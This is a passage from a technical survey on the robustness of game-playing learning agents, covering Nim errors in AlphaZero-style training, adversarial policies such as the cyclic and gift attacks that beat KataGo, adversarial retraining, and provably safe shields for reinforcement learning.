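The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because a network that always predicted a win would also score 90% with five heaps. With seven, it would score about 94% on a uniform sample of positions, far more than the trained network. Self-play may explain this difference, because the eventual winner and loser alternate turns in each game. About half of the training labels are therefore losses, compared with about 6% of all seven-heap positions. The estimate in the last column also suggests that the network had far less practice per position on larger boards, so the nim-sum may not be the only cause of the decline in accuracy.

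Individual positions give clearer evidence. On the five-heap opening, the network gave the winning move a prior of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes 7 from the heap of 9, but the network gave 97.4% to taking 8. After more than 4 million simulations, the winning move had received about nine visits. An expert can't make this error, but a champion moving first can still win, because its opening move removes the heap of 9 and this position never arises.

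With six heaps, search corrected a similar mistake. In one position the four moves with the highest priors all lost, but the winning move had 54% of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after 4 million.

With seven heaps, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all 49 opening moves. Two of the three winning moves, taking 7 from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13, received 1.15% and 0.65% of about 4 million visits, less than the 2% each move would get from an even split. The third winning move is taking 3 from the heap of 9, but Zhou and Riis instead list taking 7 from that heap, which loses, so they report no figure for the correct move.

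### Separating self-play from the difficulty of parity

The nim-sum depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Parity is often hard for neural networks to learn because every part of the input matters equally. If one heap is hidden, the rest of a Nim board may give no information about who is winning, whereas most of a Go board is usually enough to make a good guess.

Zhou and Riis ran two controls to test whether parity or self-play caused the poor results. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables and kept the rest of the training the same. On the five-heap board, the table of moves reached 80% accuracy, about twice that of the policy network. This suggests that self-play and search produced usable training data, but the network generalised badly from it. The table of values, however, did no better than the value network. Tables also hold no useful information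 about positions that never came up in training, so they offer little help on large boards.

In the other control, each player had separate heaps, so both should always take one counter at a time to save as many moves as possible. The same kind of network learned this within ten iterations. This result rules out a basic fault in the program or its input format, but is weaker evidence about parity because this game is easier in every respect.

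### Other encodings and architectures

A different network might remove the problem. Zhou and Riis did not test networks that ignore the order of the heaps or several newer variants of AlphaZero.

A network can represent perfect play on a small board. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* sets a network's weights from the known formula, without training. For Nim with three heaps of up to 7 counters, a check against every legal reply confirmed that the network wins from all 448 winning positions. Riis proved that no shallow network with tightly bounded weights and thresholds can choose winning moves on boards of every size, but the theorem does not cover ordinary networks or explain a failure on one particular board.

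Riis also found that giving the network the previous board as a second input can make the task much easier. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. In binary, 101 becomes 100, so only the last digit changes. The player can restore the nim-sum to zero by changing the same digit in another heap, here by reducing the 3 to 2. A network given both boards can identify that digit from the heap that changed, without computing the parity of the whole board.

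Riis trained two networks on a million examples with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. The network that saw only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time. The one that also saw the previous board stayed near 54% for a while and then rose above 99.99%. Almost all its errors during the plateau were in the last binary digit.

The method works only if the player's previous move left a nim-sum of zero. A policy that has played correctly so far always meets this condition, so the method covers the positions needed for a guarantee, apart from the opening move. However, a teacher supplied the correct answers for the examples, and Riis leaves open whether a policy would discover the same rule through self-play.

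Giving the program extra boards as input did not help in the self-play experiments of *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Chomp on a 9×10 board, the program agreed with an exact solver on 61% of the scored moves when given one board and 48% when given three. A move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares, so the difference between boards is not simple.

Adding the solver's answers to the training data worked better. On a 10×11 board, all 793 scored moves in 60 self-play games were correct, but the same program chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions from random play. By these tests it resembles a champion more than an expert. Neither test shows whether an opponent could beat it, because the 60 games include only replies the program chose, and some of the random positions may be impossible to reach against it.

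### Perturbed Go positions

Go programs also make mistakes in positions close to ones they handle well. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory one side already controlled. They then looked for cases where the program's evaluation or choice of move became badly wrong.

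Lan and colleagues used a strong version of KataGo, with 800 simulations per move, as the judge. Adding the stones could change the judge's estimate of the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. A move counted as a serious mistake if it reduced that chance by at least 50 points. To help the judge avoid the same mistake, they gave it the best move from the original position as a hint.

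They attacked KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one failure using up to two added stones:

| Simulations per move | Badly wrong evaluation | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These success rates are shares of games, not positions. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, so failures could be rare among positions even when the success rate is high. Search clearly helps, and 50 simulations is a small number for a Go program.

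Amateurs could see many of the mistakes. Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. With the original best move as a hint, they could confirm all the mistakes the networks made without search and 70% of those made with search.

Part of the problem was that the networks relied too heavily on the most recent move. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two versions of the move history with different last moves. Attacks on its choice of move then succeeded 58% of the time with one stone, down from 84%, and 89% of the time with two, down from 100%.

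These failures show that the programs were not experts, but they don't show that an opponent could reach the positions in a game. Each alteration adds two turns, one for each side, so the program would have to pass or play a pointless stone. The same board might arise through a different order of moves, but Lan and colleagues had no systematic way to steer a game toward it. Other researchers trained opponents to find a fixed program's weaknesses by playing whole games against it.

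## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and attempts to train them away

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that uses only legal moves to steer games towards positions that KataGo misjudges. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any human. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy because it is trained to make one particular program play badly rather than to play well in general.

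### Exploitability and trained attackers

A best response to a policy is the opponent that does best against it. The policy's exploitability is how much a best response's expected return exceeds the value of the game under perfect play.

Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays Black and White equally often. In Go, White usually gets a few points plus a half to make up for moving second. This rules out draws, so one colour always wins under perfect play, and the value of the game averaged over both colours is 0. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

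The result is only a lower bound because exploitability is a maximum over all opponents, and a trained attacker is just one. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute a true best response. One winning attacker proves that the policy has a weakness, but the policy could still lose to an untried opponent even if it has beaten every attacker trained so far.

If a program always plays the same move in the same situation, its exploitability is either 0 or 1. Unless it plays perfectly with the colour that should win, some opponent can beat it every time with both colours. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so Wang and colleagues could assume that KataGo has weaknesses. They set out to measure how much compute it would take to train an attack that exploits one, and how often the attack would win.

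Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. According to Wang and colleagues, it beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search and in 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

### How the adversary trains and searches

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they call the victim, instead of against itself. The adversary has its own network and learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the network's weights.

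The adversary's tree search also differs from ordinary MCTS. On the adversary's turns, the search selects moves with a version of PUCT. On KataGo's turns, it samples a move from KataGo's policy network instead of looking for the best reply.

Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if KataGo replies wrongly and loses if KataGo replies correctly. An ordinary search concentrates on the correct reply, so its value for the move falls towards −1. If KataGo's network plays the correct reply only 5% of the time, the modified search gives the move a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and chooses it. Averaging is appropriate because KataGo is fixed and the adversary aims to maximise its expected return against it.

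This search treats KataGo as if it chose moves directly from its network, without search. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the compute required by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues mostly used the first version, with 600 visits per move.

An adversary with random weights would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn slowly, so training began against an early KataGo network without search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, training moved on to a later network or to one with more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

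The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under the strict rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Training against the patched program led to a more serious attack.

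### The cyclic attack

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The attack goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group in an area that KataGo mostly controls.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary loosely surrounds the ring from outside.
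4. The adversary fills the ring's liberties one at a time while KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. The adversary captures the whole ring.

For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. Most of the adversary's wins in the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, are by more than 100 points.

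The adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, without the passing rule, were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The last two figures are rough because, with only 50 games, an observed rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor, just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

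### Human players and other Go programs

The adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*. The test slightly favoured Wang, because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict his moves. Even so, his wins show that the adversary had not simply become a stronger player than KataGo.

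Humans can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, beat the top-ranked bot on a popular Go server in 14 of 15 games. In the other game, the capture succeeded but the bot still won on points. Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose.

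Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an adversary that a novice can beat should almost never beat either program. It was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, with Leela Zero using 100,000 visits per move.

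### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of four to the west.

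This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, a total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice, so a ring with six liberties might appear to have twelve. A correct method would have to track where each count came from, which takes up more of the network. Wu estimated that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play offers little reward for learning such a method.

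Wu tested this by editing positions. When an edit broke the ring, KataGo's evaluation became accurate, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke a ring. The network's internal signals were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26.

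Wu was more than 70% confident that some combination of convolutions and scarce data explained the weakness. This suggests adding more rings to the training data or changing the type of network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested both remedies, along with repeated training against new adversaries. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would not make and takes a lot of computing power to beat, rather than one that plays perfectly.

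### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developers began retraining it in December 2022. They started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

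Progress has been limited partly because learning has to work backwards from the capture. Early in the retraining, Wu, writing as lightvector, observed in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that most of the improvement was in positions close to the capture. A search from an earlier position can detect the danger only if it reaches positions that the network already evaluates correctly. Correct evaluation therefore extends to earlier positions only over many versions of the network, while an attacker can look for ways to decide the fight earlier.

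Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had undergone a year of adversarial training. They took an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and trained it further. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits per move, though 64 visits are enough for the network to play at a superhuman level. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

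The new adversary exploits a different weakness with a strategy called the gift attack. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The loss of the two stones allows a large adversary group to survive when it should have died.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that similar shapes are common in real games, where a different order of moves usually makes them harmless. The network's evaluation of these positions did not change when Wu changed the superko rule. The network had apparently learned that the rule never matters in such shapes, which is almost always true.

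A cyclic attack also beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds larger rings. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

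Pelrine copied these attacks too. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, the gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo used a single visit. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the cyclic attack. The attack with larger rings beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

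Training against a few known attacks left others open, so Tseng and colleagues tried to find and fix them one after another. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps:

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Train the adversary to beat the new version of KataGo.

After nine rounds, KataGo with enough search could beat the original adversary and all eight from the earlier rounds in almost every game. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final network, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training this adversary took 26% as much computation as training the network.

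This comparison favours the attacker, because the adversary was trained after the last round of defence. A tenth round of defence would probably have stopped the ninth adversary, as earlier rounds had stopped the others. To test more fairly whether nine rounds had made new attacks hard to find, Tseng and colleagues trained fresh adversaries without using any of the intermediate networks.

One of them won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's computing power. It too captures rings, while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. Even without search of its own, it won 13% of games. Another adversary, which passes on its first few turns and then builds a ring, won 91% of games at 512 visits.

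The rings from different rounds look much alike to a human player, and someone who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them. The retrained networks learned to handle the variants they were trained on but remained vulnerable to others.

### A different type of network

The remaining defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. If the weakness came from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer might not have it.

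Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program by self-play from scratch. At 32,768 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best humans, and at a similar setting it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The further training alone for this attack took 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for the transformer. However, the transformer misjudged rings even on small boards. In one position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%.

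The weakness therefore does not require convolutions. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it, but they think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails on rings. The transformer's vulnerability to the original adversary did not decrease as its ordinary playing strength increased during training.

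### The effect of more search

Search reduced the success of every attack, but by very different amounts:

| Program under attack | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
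| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh, leaves stones open to capture | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh, passes first | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |

The gift attack also lost effectiveness quickly above about 1,000 visits. It depends on a mistake that shows up two or three moves later, so a modest search can find it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. Unless the search reaches positions where the network evaluates the threat correctly, it keeps averaging in evaluations that rate the ring as safe.

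Search also gives a program less protection against the strongest adversaries than against ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues found that the victim needed more search to overcome these adversaries than to overcome a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. Even 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, were not enough against the original adversary.

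An attacker can also adapt to a deeper search. In one of Pelrine's wins, the move that made the ring impossible to save also threatened to capture other valuable stones, which made it look like a natural move. Pelrine thinks this disguise could also work at higher visit counts.

### Whether more varied training would be enough

Wu's account suggests that the main problem is a lack of data, because rings vary in so many ways. A ring may be large or small, it may or may not contain an eye (an enclosed empty space), and the group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. Ten such yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations. An adversary usually settles on one or two that work, so nine rounds of training would cover only a small part of them.

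Some of the evidence supports this view. Defending against a known attack takes little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. Wang and colleagues also found that attacking a retrained network took more computing power for each point of win rate. They consider it plausible that with much more of this training, KataGo would take too much computing power to exploit.

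Nobody has shown this, however, and human players do not need an example of every combination. Tseng and colleagues therefore see two routes to a robust program, which are to generate many more attacks with less computation or to find training methods that generalise from a few attacks to the rest. A possible tool for the first is MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which searches for varied situations in which a program fails and does not require training an attacker. Training with a population of policies might also discover rings without human help.

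Training on a wider variety of rings would also not have found the gift attack. Choosing what to vary depends on knowing what kind of weakness to look for.

In Go, average and worst-case strength do not inherently conflict. A move that keeps a won position won does so against every opponent, so a perfect player would need no special defence against attackers. In practice, training time and network size are limited, and the nine-round network, though still superhuman, was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original, which beat it in 66% of games. This loss of strength comes from the training rather than from the rules of Go.

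### KataGo in 2026

KataGo itself has now moved to transformers. The project released its first official version with support for them in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. By November, its highest-rated network was a transformer. The project has not reported any tests of the new networks against cyclic or gift attacks in its updates. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a weakness shared by all of them might not affect the ratings.

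The new networks may be harder to attack than those that Tseng and colleagues tested, the latest of which dates from May 2024. But that group's earlier experiment shows that using a transformer does not remove the problem by itself. A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence of robustness when few people have looked for them. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many strong players had used it, before Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack.

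Even a deliberate search for attacks can make a network look safer than it is. Both fresh adversaries trained against the nine-round network stalled at a win rate of 5% or less at 4,096 visits. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped there, the network would have seemed almost safe at that setting, but the ninth adversary beat it in 59% of games. Failure to find an attack is evidence of robustness but not proof, and the evidence is stronger when the attempts are varied and well resourced.

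## Restricting a learner to moves that are provably safe

Adversarial training can correct only the mistakes that an attacker has found. In another approach, an exact algorithm computes which moves are safe whatever the adversary does, and the learner maximises its reward using only those moves. A badly trained learner may earn little reward, but it cannot violate the safety property as long as the algorithm's model of the environment is correct.

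### Safety games and winning regions

A safety game has a finite set of states, some of which are bad. At each step the policy chooses a move, and the adversary then chooses the next state from those the move allows. The policy wins if the game never enters a bad state. The winning region is the set of states from which a policy can guarantee a win whatever the adversary does.

The usual algorithm works backwards from the bad states:

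1. Mark every bad state as losing.
2. Find the unmarked states in which every move allows the adversary to choose a losing state, and mark them as losing too.
3. Repeat step 2 until it finds no more such states.

The unmarked states form the winning region. Each has at least one move after which every next state is also unmarked, so a policy that always picks such a move never leaves the region. From a marked, or losing, state, the adversary can keep choosing a next state that the algorithm marked earlier than the current one, until the game reaches a bad state. The algorithm must stop because there are finitely many states and every round except the last marks at least one.

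MCTS-Solver marks proven losses in much the same way, but it can start only from the finished games that its search reaches, while the algorithm for safety games starts from every bad state in the model.

Here is a small game with two ordinary states, A and B:

| State | Move | Reward | Next state, chosen by the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | risky | 2 | A or B |
| A | safe | 1 | A |
| B | any | 0 | A or the bad state |

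The algorithm first marks the bad state. It then marks B, because every move there lets the environment choose the bad state. It never marks A, because the safe move leads only back to A. The winning region is therefore A alone, and only the safe move stays inside it.

A learner that maximises expected reward chooses the risky move. Suppose the environment is random, and a risky move leads to B only 1% of the time. From B, the run enters the bad state half of the time and ends there. Over 100 steps, the safe move earns exactly 100. Always choosing the risky move in A earns about 157 on average, although 39% of the runs end in the bad state. No other policy has a higher expected return. A large enough penalty for the bad state would deter the learner, but how large it must be depends on the environment's probabilities.

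The restriction to safe moves does not depend on those probabilities. It lowers the average score by 57 points in this environment, and it prevents a violation in every environment that follows the table.

### Shields

A shield enforces such a restriction while a learner trains and after training ends. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe two kinds:

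- A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe moves to choose from.
- A post-posed shield lets the learner choose any move, and replaces the move only if it is unsafe. It also works with a policy that has already finished training.

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe move, the designer can either penalize the learner for that move or give it the reward the replacement earned. In both cases, the final policy may still choose unsafe moves, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

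One of their examples is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The controller is not told how energy use depends on the water level, so it has to learn how to save energy. The shield needs only the rules and the flow limits.

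The resulting game has 602 states. Its shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres in the three seconds after the valve closes. In both cases the shield acts several seconds before any violation would occur.

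Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield blocks a move only if, in some environment that fits the model, that move could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) accordingly builds its shields from the "maximally permissive winning strategy" of a safety game, which allows every move that stays in the winning region.

The environment and the shield together form a Markov decision process with fewer moves. A learning algorithm that converges in Markov decision processes therefore converges here to the best safe policy. This holds only if the learner can observe the shield's state and the shield chooses replacement moves by a fixed rule.

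Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. They report no safety violations by the shielded learners, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners usually learned faster too, although scores in *Seaquest* were about the same with and without a shield. In one grid world, most of the shielded learners settled on a suboptimal path. The exception was a learner that could rank three moves and was not penalized for unsafe choices. The shield took the first safe move in its ranking. These environments were simple, and the learning algorithms are now old, but the safety guarantee does not depend on how good the learner is.

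Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties. A shield against disagreement, for example, would allow a protocol that never decides anything, unless the specification also sets a deadline for deciding.

### Shields that permit some risk

In some environments every move carries a risk, and in others the completely safe moves achieve very little. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore proposed a shield that permits small risks. It treats the adversary as random, with probabilities that a program estimates from observed behaviour. For each move, the shield uses the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy could achieve after making that move. Call this probability v, and let v* be its value for the safest move. The shield allows a move only if

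δ · v ≤ v*

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest moves. With δ = 0.5, it allows moves up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

This rule limits the risk of each move but not the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy has two opportunities to take an extra 10% risk of failure before a final 10% risk that it can't avoid. Taking the first opportunity raises the lowest achievable probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1, and it allows the second for the same reason. A policy that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. With 20 such opportunities, the figure could reach 89%.

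If the limit in this example were 20%, a policy could take either extra risk but not both. A shield that enforces the limit must therefore keep a record of what the policy has already done.

Even a shield with memory cannot, in general, both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and leave alone every policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues proved this with an example. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin flip leads to one of two states, in each of which the policy can make a harmless move or a fatal one. A policy that makes the fatal move in only one state is acceptable, but a policy that makes it in both always fails. During a run, the shield observes the policy's choice in only one of the states. If it allows the fatal move in both states, it lets the unacceptable policy through. If it blocks the fatal move in either state, it interferes with an acceptable policy. The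 conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because a single fatal move in any state then makes a policy unacceptable.

They therefore designed shields that guarantee the limit is kept while restricting the policy as little as possible. One version works online, starting with only the safest moves allowed. After each run, it reviews the choices the policy proposed and adds them if even the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. It must wait until the run is over because updating the shield after every move could let unsafe policies through.

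The table shows results for policies that maximise reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed. The δ-shield here is an additive version of the rule above.

| Task | Limit | Classical shield | δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5% | 0%, 77% | 48%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone delivery, smaller map | 20% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% |
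| Drone delivery, larger map | 20% | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

On the larger map, the δ-shield happened to stay within the limit while allowing more choices than the online shield. In the other two tasks, it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. The online shield stayed within the limit in all three tasks, but it needs a complete model with exact probabilities and used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory. For a property that must hold in every scenario, the limit is zero and the classical shield is still the right choice.

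### Symbolic advice for tree search

The same idea can restrict the moves that a tree search considers. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues apply logical formulas, which they call symbolic advice, in two parts of MCTS. Selection advice limits which moves the search may follow inside the tree. Simulation advice limits the random runs used to evaluate a new position. In their Pac-Man experiments, simulation advice allowed only runs in which no ghost touches Pac-Man.

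During selection, a solver checks whether a move is safe for a fixed number of steps. At each step, Pac-Man must have a safe next move for every way the ghosts could respond. The solver is therefore solving a short safety game from the current position, so the program never has to compute the winning region of the whole game.

The search keeps the convergence guarantees of UCT if the selection advice meets two conditions:

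- The program can always follow the advice, whatever the environment does, without running out of permitted moves.
- Some optimal policy follows the advice.

The proof treats the pruned tree as a smaller decision problem. The first condition ensures that pruning removes only the program's own moves, so the probabilities of the environment's responses stay the same. MCTS then converges to the best value in the pruned tree, which by the second condition is also the best value in the full tree. The simulation advice does not have to meet either condition because it affects only the first estimate of each new position, and the influence of that estimate fades as the search continues.

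The proof relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's original argument, so it also has the gap that Shah and colleagues found there. The step from the full tree to the pruned one does not involve the gap and should carry over to a corrected theorem.

In the game with states A and B, advice to avoid the bad state fails the second condition, because the risky move has the higher expected return in the benign environment. The search would converge to the best safe policy instead of the best policy overall, and a designer who needs a guarantee would want the safe policy.

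Busatto-Gaston and colleagues played 100 games with each method. The search looked up to ten steps ahead, but the safety check for selection covered only three. The wins on the smaller of two mazes were:

| Method | Four random ghosts | Three random ghosts and one that usually chases Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 17 | 11 |
| Selection advice | 25 | 16 |
| Simulation advice | 71 | 27 |
| Both | 85 | 33 |
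| Human players | 44 | 24 |

On the larger maze with four random ghosts, plain MCTS won one game and the version with both kinds of advice won 95. The advice made each decision take about three times as long, but the extra time explains little of the improvement. With three times as much computation, plain MCTS won only 26% of games on the smaller maze.

Most of the gain came from the simulation advice, which improves the estimates but guarantees nothing. The selection advice can guarantee safety only when a safe strategy exists, and only for three steps at a time. Even with both kinds of advice, Pac-Man lost 15 of the 100 games against random ghosts.

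A short check is enough if it guarantees that there will always be another safe move. For example, with a single ghost and no dead ends, looking one step ahead keeps Pac-Man safe forever. In other games, a designer could compute the winning region in advance and use the resulting shield as selection advice. The search would then have both the shield's lasting safety guarantee and the convergence of MCTS.

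### Beyond worst-case synthesis

Some requirements set a minimum level of performance instead of forbidding certain states. In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) study how to find policies that meet one threshold against every possible environment and a stricter one on average against an expected environment. They call this problem "beyond worst-case synthesis".

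The main example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes and wants the average journey to be as short as possible. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 21, 31 or 71 minutes, depending on traffic. The train leaves on 90% of attempts. When it is delayed, the commuter can wait and try again or go home and cycle.

| Plan | Average time in minutes | Longest possible time in minutes |
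|---|---|---|
| Drive | 33 | 71 |
| Cycle | 45 | 45 |
| Wait for the train however long it takes | 37.44 | unlimited |
| Try the train, but cycle after three delays | 37.45 | 58 |

The last plan meets the deadline and is much faster on average than cycling. The guarantee adds only about half a second to the average journey compared with waiting indefinitely for the train, because three delays in a row happen once in a thousand journeys.

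To find this plan, the algorithm treats the time already spent as part of each state. After the third delay, the commuter is in the waiting room at minute 11. Going home and cycling would mean arriving at minute 58, but waiting through a fourth delay first would push the arrival to minute 62, past the deadline. The algorithm therefore removes the option of waiting again, along with every other choice that could miss the deadline, and then minimises the average time over the remaining choices. This applies the shield method to a larger set of states. The commuter needs memory, since the right choice in the waiting room depends on how many delays there have been.

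The method does not carry over to the long-run average reward per step. Bruyère and colleagues explain that there is no obvious finite way to represent all the policies that meet a threshold for this average. Their solution instead alternates between two strategies. If the required average is above zero, it works as follows:

1. Play the strategy with the best expected average for K steps and add up the rewards.
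2. If the total is positive, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, play the strategy with the best worst-case average for L steps, then return to step 1.

For example, suppose K is 100 and no step loses more than 10 points. The total after these 100 steps is then at least −1,000. If the worst-case strategy always gains at least 1 point per step, 1,001 steps of it are enough to bring the total above zero. If this recovery is needed only once in a million rounds, it adds an average of about 0.001 steps to each 100-step round.

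As K increases, the probability of needing a recovery falls exponentially, while the required L grows only polynomially. In the parts of a game where this strategy works, the expected average can therefore come as close as desired to the best unrestricted average. Some other parts have a high expected average but no way to guarantee the threshold, so the policy may have to avoid them.

Bruyère and colleagues also compared the difficulty of deciding whether a suitable policy exists:

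| Goal | Worst case only | Expected value only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | NP ∩ coNP | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Cost of reaching a target | polynomial time | polynomial time | pseudo-polynomial time, NP-hard |

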